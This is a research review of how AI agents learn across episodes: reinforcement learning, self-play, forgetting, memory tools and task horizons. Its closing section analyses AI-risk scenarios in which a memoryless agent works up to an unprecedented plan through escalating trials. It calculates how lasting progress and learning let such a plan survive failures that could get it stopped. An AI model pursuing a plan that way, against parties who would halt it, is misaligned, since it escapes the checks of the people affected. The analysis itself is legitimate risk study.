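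GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. After a lost game of fifty moves, it makes all fifty less likely, including the good ones. Over many games, the good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, so the errors tend to cancel. This is one reason this kind of training needs so many episodes, while an agent can write a useful note after one.

### Training through self-play

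Games suit reinforcement learning because the result of a game can serve as the reward, but the developer has to choose an opponent. A model trained against a fixed opponent can win by exploiting that opponent's weaknesses without becoming good at the game. In self-play, the model plays against itself, so its opponent improves as the model improves.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a version with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. The model receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, only when the game ends. Its advantage is

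A = reward − running average of rewards for that role in that game

Separate averages matter because one role can be easier to win from than the other. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4 and the other player −0.4. A win, which scores 1, then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

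The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The self-play model started as a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The last column shows an instruction-tuned model with no self-play training.

| Game | Base model | After self-play on three games | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
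| Simple negotiation | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake (new) | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice (new) | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Skill spread to the three new games, but comparing the self-play model with the base model exaggerates how much. The base model won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player who moved at random, so it probably often failed to produce sensible moves. The instruction-tuned model is a fairer comparison. The self-play model scored 2 to 9 points higher on the new games and averaged 59.5% over all six games, while the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6%.

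The same pattern appears in tests unrelated to games. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3 4B's base model on eight reasoning tests, mostly mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. But self-play added 2.0 points for a Llama model already trained to follow instructions and 1.4 points for a DeepSeek model already trained to reason. Some of the base model's larger gain probably came from learning things that ordinary training also teaches.

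Liu, Yu and colleagues think habits such as working through cases one by one carried over from the games to mathematics. When another model classified the written reasoning, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematical solutions. Expected-value calculations were more common in games (78%) than in mathematics (28%), where fewer problems call for them.

Another model in the same study trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved less elsewhere than the self-play model did. MemoPilot's notes showed a similar difference between learning to beat one opponent and learning to play well.

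### New ability or better reliability

A model that wins more games after training may have found new strategies, or it may use old ones more consistently. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They usually make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

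Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. For example, on a test of 100 problems, a model might start with a 5% chance per attempt on each of 80 problems and no chance on the rest. After training, it might have a 60% chance per attempt on each of 70 problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
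|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 8% | 45% | 77% |
| After training | 42% | 59% | 70% | 70% |

Training made this model ten times as reliable but left it able to solve fewer problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems before training than after it.

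Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The original model solved 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems, and on 24 of them Yue and colleagues found at least one attempt with correct reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly selects reasoning the model could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, added new reasoning. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest longer training and multi-step interaction might do better.

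The main counterevidence from longer training is ProRL (2025), which *BroRL* credits with showing that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. According to *Aryabhata 2*, ProRL's gains continued over thousands of training steps, so shorter runs may miss the effect. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 200 training steps raised a Qwen3 14B model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

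The model's starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved only reliability when the model had already been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions. When training started directly from a base model that hadn't finished pre-training, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also started as base models, but this result doesn't refute theirs, because their base models sometimes needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained ones.

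The training objective could also be part of the problem. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified objective solved every competition problem that either the original model or a GRPO-trained one solved, plus three that neither did. This is direct evidence that the model could solve a wider range of problems, though three is a small number.

For factual knowledge, by contrast, the evidence suggests that training makes facts already in the weights easier to recall. The trained models in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) recalled facts far better than the original models with up to 64 attempts, but the original models nearly matched them with 256.

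### Evidence from agents

Agents might differ from models that answer in one go because they can use the result of one action to choose the next. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen, and concluded that the agent had gained new ability. But greater reliability could produce the same result. In the invented example above, the trained model also does better with two attempts (59%) than the original does with sixteen (45%), although it can solve fewer problems. Stronger evidence of new ability comes from prompts the agent solved for the first time after a round of training.

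Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They compared the original Qwen2.5 7B agent with two trained copies. They trained one copy with GRPO and the other by imitating expert searches, using the same 200 questions for both. Each agent then had 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. Some questions required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

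| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Original | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on linked searches. On those questions, the GRPO agent solved five that the original agent didn't and failed one that the original solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The GRPO agent's lead over the imitation agent is more convincing. It solved nine questions that the imitation agent didn't and failed one that the imitation agent solved, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

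Even 64 failures don't prove that an agent can't answer a question, since an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time. The GRPO agent also gained three problems and lost three in mathematics, which it never trained on.

The paper's analysis of the searches suggests that GRPO mostly shifted the agent toward strategies it already had. The original agent tried an average of 40 different search sequences per question, compared with 46 for the GRPO agent and 15 for the imitation agent. The GRPO agent seems to have improved mainly at using what it found, rather than at finding unusual searches.

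The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability is therefore partly settled. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes a model's existing ability more reliable without adding much, but the method isn't inherently limited to that. For agents, the evidence of new ability is promising but limited.

The difference between learning new steps and performing known steps more reliably may matter less for long plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole plan about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it completes the plan about 35% of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

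### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, because the same weights serve many tasks. An update that improves play against a poker opponent who calls too often also changes weights that the model uses for arithmetic or French. If developers train on one topic after another, the later training has no examples of earlier topics to correct this damage, as it would if all the topics were mixed together. Adding old material to the new training helps, but the amount needed grows as the model learns more.

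In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

Their own method reduced the loss to 11% while teaching the facts at least as well. It replaces one layer of the model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a few for each word. Training then changes only the slots that the new material uses unusually heavily. Each slot's score is

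share of the new material's reads × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores log 1, which is zero, so training leaves it alone. For a slot that appears in nine, the logarithm is about 4.6.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds such memory to already-trained models and also reports little forgetting. Both experiments taught facts, which an agent could keep in a note instead. Lin and colleagues name coding skill gained through experience as a goal for later work. A strategy affects many decisions, so it may be harder than a fact to confine to a few slots.

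### Updating weights during use

If forgetting were under control, an agent could in principle train itself between episodes without waiting for the next release. In SEAL, built by Zweiger and colleagues, a model writes its own training material. It lists the implications of a new passage, and the harness fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. SEAL keeps the material that helped most and trains the model to write more like it, as ReST-EM does.

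Before any update, Qwen2.5 7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications written by the model itself raised the score to 39.7% when the model wrote them before SEAL's training, and to 47.0% when it wrote them afterward. Material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3%.

SEAL's success rate on simplified ARC puzzles rose from 20% to 72.5% after it learned to choose its training settings. The test used only eight puzzles, all of which the researchers knew the model could solve with the right settings.

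SEAL requires a lot of computation because the model must be fine-tuned and tested separately for each candidate, which takes 30 to 45 seconds each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five candidates per passage would take about four to six hours if run one after another. Scoring the candidates also requires questions with known answers. Forgetting is still a problem, as the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell when it was trained on new ones.

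Some methods avoid lasting damage by changing the model's weights only temporarily. In test-time training, a model adapts its weights to the current problem. Test-time self-improvement (TT-SI) applies this to agents. The model identifies cases where its predictions are uncertain, generates similar examples and trains on them before it answers. If the harness then restores the original weights, the agent may do better on that case but keeps none of the improvement for the next one.

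Self-distillation aims for lasting change with less forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an expert's solution in its context and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

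The student learns from its own answers, so the corrections address mistakes it actually makes. The teacher is the same model with extra information, so its answers stay close to what the student would write, which limits the damage to other skills. In one test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of cases alone and 100% when it could see a solution, so the version with the solution was a good teacher.

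With this method, one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept its earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. The gains also held when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, which suggests that training did more than make it reliable. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It worked better than ordinary fine-tuning with larger models but worse with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the solutions.

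Shenfeld and colleagues rely on expert solutions, so their result doesn't show that an agent can teach itself from its own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes SDPO, a version that comes closer to this. According to *MulFeRL* (2026), the teacher in SDPO receives written feedback on the student's attempt instead of an expert solution. The model can then learn which words to change, whereas GRPO indicates only whether the whole attempt was better than average. SDPO resembles Reflexion, except that training stores the lesson in the model's weights.

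### Changing the output but not the weights

An agent can also use past rewards directly while its weights stay frozen. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called JitRL that stores each situation an agent met, the action it took and the reward that followed. When the agent meets a similar situation, the harness compares the average reward after each action with the average over all of them. It then adjusts the model's score for the action:

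new score = old score + β × (average reward for this action − average reward for all actions)

The constant β sets how strongly experience counts against the model's own judgement.

In one case, an agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model scored the "Catalog" page 0.90 and the "Marketing" page 0.70, although the reviews were under "Marketing". Past rewards changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only options, the chance of choosing "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

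JitRL does well when experience is limited. Over 50 episodes of the text adventure Zork 1, Qwen3 32B averaged 42.1 points with JitRL and 16.2 with GRPO. On WebArena's browsing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 51% of its fifth attempts with JitRL, compared with 43% with past transcripts in its context and 36% with no memory.

JitRL's advantage over training is less clear when the developer has plenty of data. In the paper's main comparison, JitRL scored 60.0% on 165 browsing tasks, and WebRL, which trains the weights, scored 46.1%. But JitRL used Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL used Llama 3.1 70B. When both used the Llama model and learned from the same separate set of tasks, WebRL scored 46.1% and JitRL 40.9%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. WebRL cost far more, at about $9,900 compared with $200 for JitRL.

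JitRL lets a running agent benefit from its earlier episodes while the model's weights stay frozen. The model therefore keeps its other skills, and an operator can undo a lesson by deleting its record from memory. However, the agent can choose only among actions that the frozen model proposes or that its memory already contains. Training the weights changes what the model proposes, so after many updates it may try actions that the original model would almost never have proposed.

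## Do deployed agents really start every episode from nothing?

Agents in these experiments carried lessons forward because researchers built systems for that purpose. Sceptics argue that agents in ordinary use forget everything when a session ends, so their users have to do the learning.

### The case from forgetting

Patel (2025), a podcaster, made this argument in a widely read essay in June 2025. Patel had spent more than 100 hours building tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. When Patel wrote an essay with a model passage by passage, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after about four paragraphs of corrections. That improvement disappeared when the session ended, and Patel had to make the same corrections again for the next essay.

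If an agent starts each session afresh and needs an hour of correction before its work is usable, the user spends 100 hours correcting it over 100 sessions. A human assistant would need that hour only once. The user can put the corrections into the prompt instead, but still has to notice each mistake, find its cause and word the lesson. Patel tried this and got nothing close to the improvement of a human employee, such as Patel's editors, who got better by noticing many small things themselves.

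Patel also doubts that words can carry this kind of skill at all, and compares the problem to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. Each student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake, and the next student gets written instructions. No set of instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel expects text summaries of experience to fail in a similar way, and found that they can fail even in programming. The coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken a long time to find, because the summary written during compaction left out the reason for it.

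Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the model's weights being frozen. On Patel's podcast in September 2025, he discussed whether language models are a dead end, and he returned to the subject in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. When the interviewer pointed out that assistants store memories about their users, he answered that "their weights never change."

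Sutton starts from what he and his former student Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent learns in advance is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it encounters. This applies strongly to strategy, because no training set can include what a particular negotiator will think in a future meeting. Javed adds that people who make discoveries first build new concepts from their experience and then plan with them, and that current systems lack this skill.

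Their remedy would not help today's agents. It gives each weight its own learning speed, so that new lessons leave most of the model unchanged, and keeps adding new random units for the model to develop. Javed thinks developers would have to train a model from scratch to use it.

### How the argument has changed

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asked why laboratories were training models to use browsers and spreadsheets if models would soon learn such skills on the job. Patel expected a first, partial version of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the problem, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

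By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel had changed the saxophone example so that each student writes notes for the next one. Even an endless line of students never produces a good first performance. Patel had complained in the first version that people had to write the lessons. He now accepts that agents write their own, but denies that this is enough for a whole job.

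The example is strongest for skills that are hard to describe, and weaker for an agent that already has most of the skill and lacks only a few local facts, as with the calling station. Strategic lessons fall in between. The lesson from Haunted Inn, to reserve rooms for the guests with the fewest options, fits in one sentence, but a feel for when a negotiator is about to walk away may not.

Other replies question whether the weights need to change. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, called continual learning as Patel presents it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and suggested that better access to the user's information could address it. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

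Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply to Patel's first essay. He argued that people seem to learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could let a model do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are shrinking.

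### Five ways for state to survive

Whether an agent starts with nothing is a separate question from how much it can learn from notes. Information from earlier episodes can reach a later one by at least five routes, and different people control them.

| Route | Example | Who can read, limit or erase it | Without any setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory files | Anthropic's memory tool | The developer who runs the store; the agent can also edit and delete files | Nothing survives |
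| Files and code in the workspace | Program code, progress logs and feature checklists | Whoever controls the workspace, and any agent with access to it | Finished work normally stays; logs depend on the agent or developer |
| Notes shared between agents | A table of contract terms in one of Anthropic's wiki tests | Whoever runs the shared store; any agent that can write to it | Agents share nothing |
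| Standing instructions | The system prompt, which the harness adds to every session | The user or developer who writes them | They stay the same until someone edits them |
| Logs used for training | Cursor's Tab, a model that completes code as people type | The company that trains the model | The company's data policy decides |

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced the memory tool in September 2025, three months after Patel's first essay. The model issues a command to view, create, edit or delete a file, and the developer's own software, which stores the files, carries out the command and returns the result. In an example from the tool's documentation, *Memory tool* (as of April 2026), a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The agent looks in its memory folder, opens a file of customer service guidelines, and then asks for the details of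 the ticket.

This arrangement lets the developer read every note, block a change, cap file sizes and delete files that no agent has opened for a long time. Anthropic suggests the last two and also recommends filtering out sensitive information, although Claude usually refuses to write it down. Customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep none of the data that passes through the tool, but the agent is still not stateless, because the files remain on the developer's systems.

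An agent without a memory folder can still find the results of its earlier work in a software project, because it sees the current code. If it adds a test for a bug in the first episode, it can run that test in the second without knowing who wrote it or why. Researchers can prevent this by resetting the workspace between episodes, but a firm that uses an agent to fix its software would lose the fixes if it did the same.

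Anthropic recommends deliberately using this route in long projects. The first session creates a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any script that starts the project. Each later session reads these first and updates the log before it ends. An agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, because later sessions will rely on that entry.

The developer runs the memory store, so several agents can use the same folder. One agent's discovery could then help all of them, but its mistakes could also mislead them. The tool's delete command also removes a folder and everything in it. In Anthropic's wiki test, agents that shared a table overwrote each other's entries.

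The sceptics' description fits standing instructions best, because a person usually has to notice the problem and write the lesson. These instructions can also control what an agent learns for itself. For example, a developer can tell it to record only information about one topic.

Javed says that the weights of Cursor's Tab change with use, and thinks that Composer, another Cursor model, works the same way. As Javed understands it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of people and makes one update from the whole batch. Users have no separate copy of the model to correct, so anything specific that one user wants to teach it has to compete with everyone else's data.

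Running a separate copy of a model for each customer would be expensive. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company might have that much traffic for its own version of the weights, but one person with their own version might pay more than 100 times as much for the same computing. Patel also predicts that laboratories will offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse.

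### What is possible and what is switched on

An agent has no memory folder unless the developer adds the memory tool to a request and supplies the code that carries out its commands. Once the tool is on, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the agent to check the memory folder before doing anything else, to record its progress, and to assume that the context could reset at any moment.

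With Anthropic's dreaming feature, Claude also checks and adds to its memory between sessions. Anthropic presented it at a 2026 developer conference as part of turning its managed agents into "self-learning systems".

Companies that build products on the same model can choose different memory defaults, so a user can't tell from the model's name whether an agent will remember the last session. Anthropic's memory tool is evidence that deployed agents can keep notes, but not that most of them do, because neither its announcement nor its documentation gives figures for how many developers use it.

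### Many attempts inside one episode

An agent can also learn without carrying anything between episodes, if a single episode is long enough. Whoever sets the task decides where an episode ends. If each poker hand is a separate task, a stateless agent starts every hand knowing nothing about its opponent. If the task is to win as many chips as possible over 120 hands, all 120 belong to one episode, and the same agent can use the first twenty to study how its opponent plays. Patel's model also improved within a single episode, by learning from four paragraphs of corrections.

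Even short episodes can include many attempts. In Qin and colleagues' 30-minute research tasks, the stateless agents started well behind those with a history but had nearly caught up by the end. Some of this improvement required no learning, since the best of many solutions tends to beat the best of a few.

Gain, an agent's stateful score minus its stateless score, can't detect what the agent learns during an episode. Both scores include the benefit of that learning, so it cancels out, and an agent that learns a great deal in every episode could still have a gain of zero.

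Agents can now finish much longer tasks than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

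These horizons have also grown well past three hours. In June 2025, Greenblatt argued that forgetting wasn't what held agents back in most useful work, since they couldn't yet match software engineers who had that long for a task.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. If an agent worked five times as fast, it would take about 5.4 hours. At ten minutes per trial, that is enough time for about 32 trials, each of which can build on the ones before.

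The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that different assumptions barely changed the doubling time but changed the horizons more. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of up to that size would put the true figure between about 12 and 62 hours.

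Horizons in everyday work look far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives those figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. But a horizon measures what an agent can finish, and an agent that keeps failing may go on trying for hours.

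Whether an agent learns from those failures depends on the feedback it gets. A coding agent can run its tests after every change, but METR also included tasks without such checks. One was to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use. An agent that can't tell whether its designs are good has little to learn from making thirty of them.

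Compaction limits learning inside an episode too. Suppose that each compaction keeps a given lesson 90% of the time. After five compactions, the chance that the lesson is still in the context is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

and after ten it is about 0.35. A lesson saved in a file doesn't face this risk each time, provided that the agent opens the file. Anthropic therefore recommends using the memory tool together with compaction in long runs.

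Anthropic also offers context editing, which deletes old tool results but keeps the rest of the conversation. Anthropic reports that this improved performance by 29% on an internal test of long searches, and by 39% when combined with the memory tool. Adding memory therefore improved performance by about 8% over editing alone (1.39/1.29). The test measured how well agents completed long tasks, not whether they improved with practice. Deleting old results can make learning harder, because they may include evidence the agent needs later to explain an earlier failure.

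## Would working up through small trials require learning between episodes?

An agent with no memory can't improve from one episode to the next, but it might still finish a plan that takes many episodes. Suppose an agent has to get 500 rival shops to buy from a powerful supplier through a kind of joint contract that nobody has used before. It might start with two shops, then try 10, 50, 200 and finally all 500. Working up to an unprecedented plan through trials that start small and grow is called incremental escalation.

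### The escalation argument

The argument that a forgetful agent can't do this has four premises:

1. An unprecedented plan needs skill that the model lacks.
2. The agent can get this skill only from trials.
3. Each trial is a separate episode.
4. A stateless agent keeps nothing between episodes.

Each of the first three premises is false in some cases, and the fourth rules out less than it seems to. The premises therefore don't establish that the agent would start on the 500 shops with no more skill than it had for the first two, or that it couldn't carry out the plan.

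The first premise doesn't account for plans that are new even though every step is familiar. A model learns in training how to write to a shop owner, draft a contract and estimate a discount, so perhaps only the combination and the scale are new. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects early AI systems to carry out impressive technical projects this way. Developers would train them on smaller tasks with short feedback loops, then combine those skills in large collaborative projects that at first involve many people. The premise holds only if some step needs a skill the model doesn't have and can't work out.

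The second premise is true of some skills, but the deployed agent doesn't have to run the trials itself. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, gives the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. AlphaZero's trials took place during training, and it didn't need to remember each one afterwards. This works for Go because a computer can play millions of games cheaply. Yudkowsky points out that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. A million failed contracts with real shops would also cost too much. For plans like these, the model has to practise on something cheaper, and the skill may not carry over.

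The third premise depends on where an episode ends. As with the 120 hands of poker, whoever sets the task can make all the trials part of one long episode. However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, and identifies this self-conditioning as a significant cause of failure in long runs. Starting a new episode clears those mistakes from the context. And if shop owners take weeks to reply, the plan may take longer than any single run can last.

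The fourth premise is true by definition, but it describes only the agent. Its surroundings can change, and those changes can last.

### Progress that lasts without learning

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

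Simon calculated that if each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. MIT notes on the paper credit Nancy Lynch with spotting that this figure is too high by a factor of about two. Counting the parts that have to be put back, Tempus makes about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the correct ratio is about 2,000. Hora is no more skilful than Tempus and doesn't improve with practice. He finishes sooner because interruptions undo less of his work.

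Signed contracts could do the same for the agent. If ten shops have signed, the agent starts the next episode with ten shops, even if it doesn't remember persuading them. But if every offer lapses when an episode ends, the agent is in Tempus's position.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried something similar with software in early 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Each of the nearly 2,000 sessions began in a fresh workspace with no context from earlier ones, but the code stayed in a shared store. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system for three types of chip.

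The agents also kept progress files and sometimes lists of failed approaches, so they were not completely stateless, and the experiment doesn't show how far they would have got with the code alone. The project was long but not unprecedented, since compilers are familiar programs. Saved progress also didn't make up for missing skill, because Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and the best of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real program.

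The project also shows what an agent needs before it can build on progress it doesn't remember:

- Something has to restart the series with the same goal. Carlini used a simple loop that gave every session the same prompt, which asked the agent to split the problem into small pieces and work out what to do next.
- The agent has to see how far the work has got. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that agents often fail to recover or update this information, and proposes an independent check after each stage.
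- Finished work has to stay finished. Near the end of the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from submitting changes that did this.

### A ladder of five steps

A simple calculation shows how much lasting progress is worth. Suppose the plan with the shops has five steps, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of success each time it tries one. If it gets only one try per step, its chance of finishing is

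0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

Now suppose it gets five tries per step, and a completed step stays completed. The chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, so the chance of finishing all five steps is

0.832⁵ ≈ 0.40

The agent is about 160 times as likely to finish, although it is no better at the last step than at the first. With no limit on tries, it would need about 17 on average, or about 590 if every failure sent it back to the first step.

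The calculation assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It suggests that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose each step is equally likely to be one the agent completes on 60% of its tries or one it can never complete. Its average chance per try is still 0.3, but its chance of completing a step within five tries is now only about 49.5%, and its chance of finishing the ladder falls from 0.40 to 0.03. A stateless agent is especially prone to this problem because it starts every try from the same point and may keep choosing the same failing approach.

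The compiler project had a step like this. To start Linux on one type of chip, the agents had to generate a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but theirs was over 60. Carlini tried hard to overcome this and other limitations but did not fully succeed. The agents' compiler uses GCC, a standard human-written compiler, for that part.

### When failures are costly

So far, a failure has cost the agent only time. But a shop owner who gets a clumsy offer might warn the supplier, who could then stop the whole plan. Suppose each failure has a 0.2 chance of ending the series. Each try now has three possible results: success (0.3), a harmless failure (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or a failure that ends everything (0.14). The chance of completing a step within five tries is

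0.3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + 0.56⁴) ≈ 0.6443

and the chance of finishing all five steps is 0.6443⁵, or about 0.11.

Now suppose the agent learns enough from completing the first step to raise its chance per try to 0.6 on the other four. A harmless failure on those steps has a chance of 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the chance of completing each one is

0.6 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.32² + 0.32³ + 0.32⁴) ≈ 0.8794

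The chance of finishing is then 0.6443 × 0.8794⁴, or about 0.39. Learning has almost exactly made up for the danger. The table gives the same comparison for other conditions:

| Conditions | Chance of finishing without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Five tries per step, and failures can end the series | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Five tries per step, and failures are harmless | 0.40 | 0.80 |
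| Unlimited tries, and failures can end the series | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited tries, and failures are harmless | 1 | 1 |

An agent that never learns will eventually succeed if failures are harmless and tries are unlimited, so learning only saves time. More tries barely help if a failure can end the series. Without learning, going from five tries to an unlimited number raises the chance of success only from 0.11 to 0.15, because the agent usually succeeds or is stopped within five tries. Learning raises the chance to about 0.4, whether the agent has five tries or an unlimited number.

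Learning therefore matters most when failures have serious consequences. When tries are limited, each failure uses one up, so learning also helps a lot in the third row.

The consequences of failure affect which plans a forgetful agent could carry out. It can try thousands of versions of a program in a private workspace, where each failure uses a little computing time, but it can't do the same with negotiations because every failure makes the other side less patient.

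### Feedback that comes late

Even an agent with a perfect memory might fail to work up through small trials if it can't tell whether it is making progress. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 possible settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because each dial can be solved separately.

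The clicks reduce the number of tries needed by a factor of 10¹⁷, while remembering which settings have been tried only about halves it, with or without the clicks. A person who heard the clicks but kept forgetting which settings they had tried would need about 1,000 tries, as long as something marked the dials that were already right.

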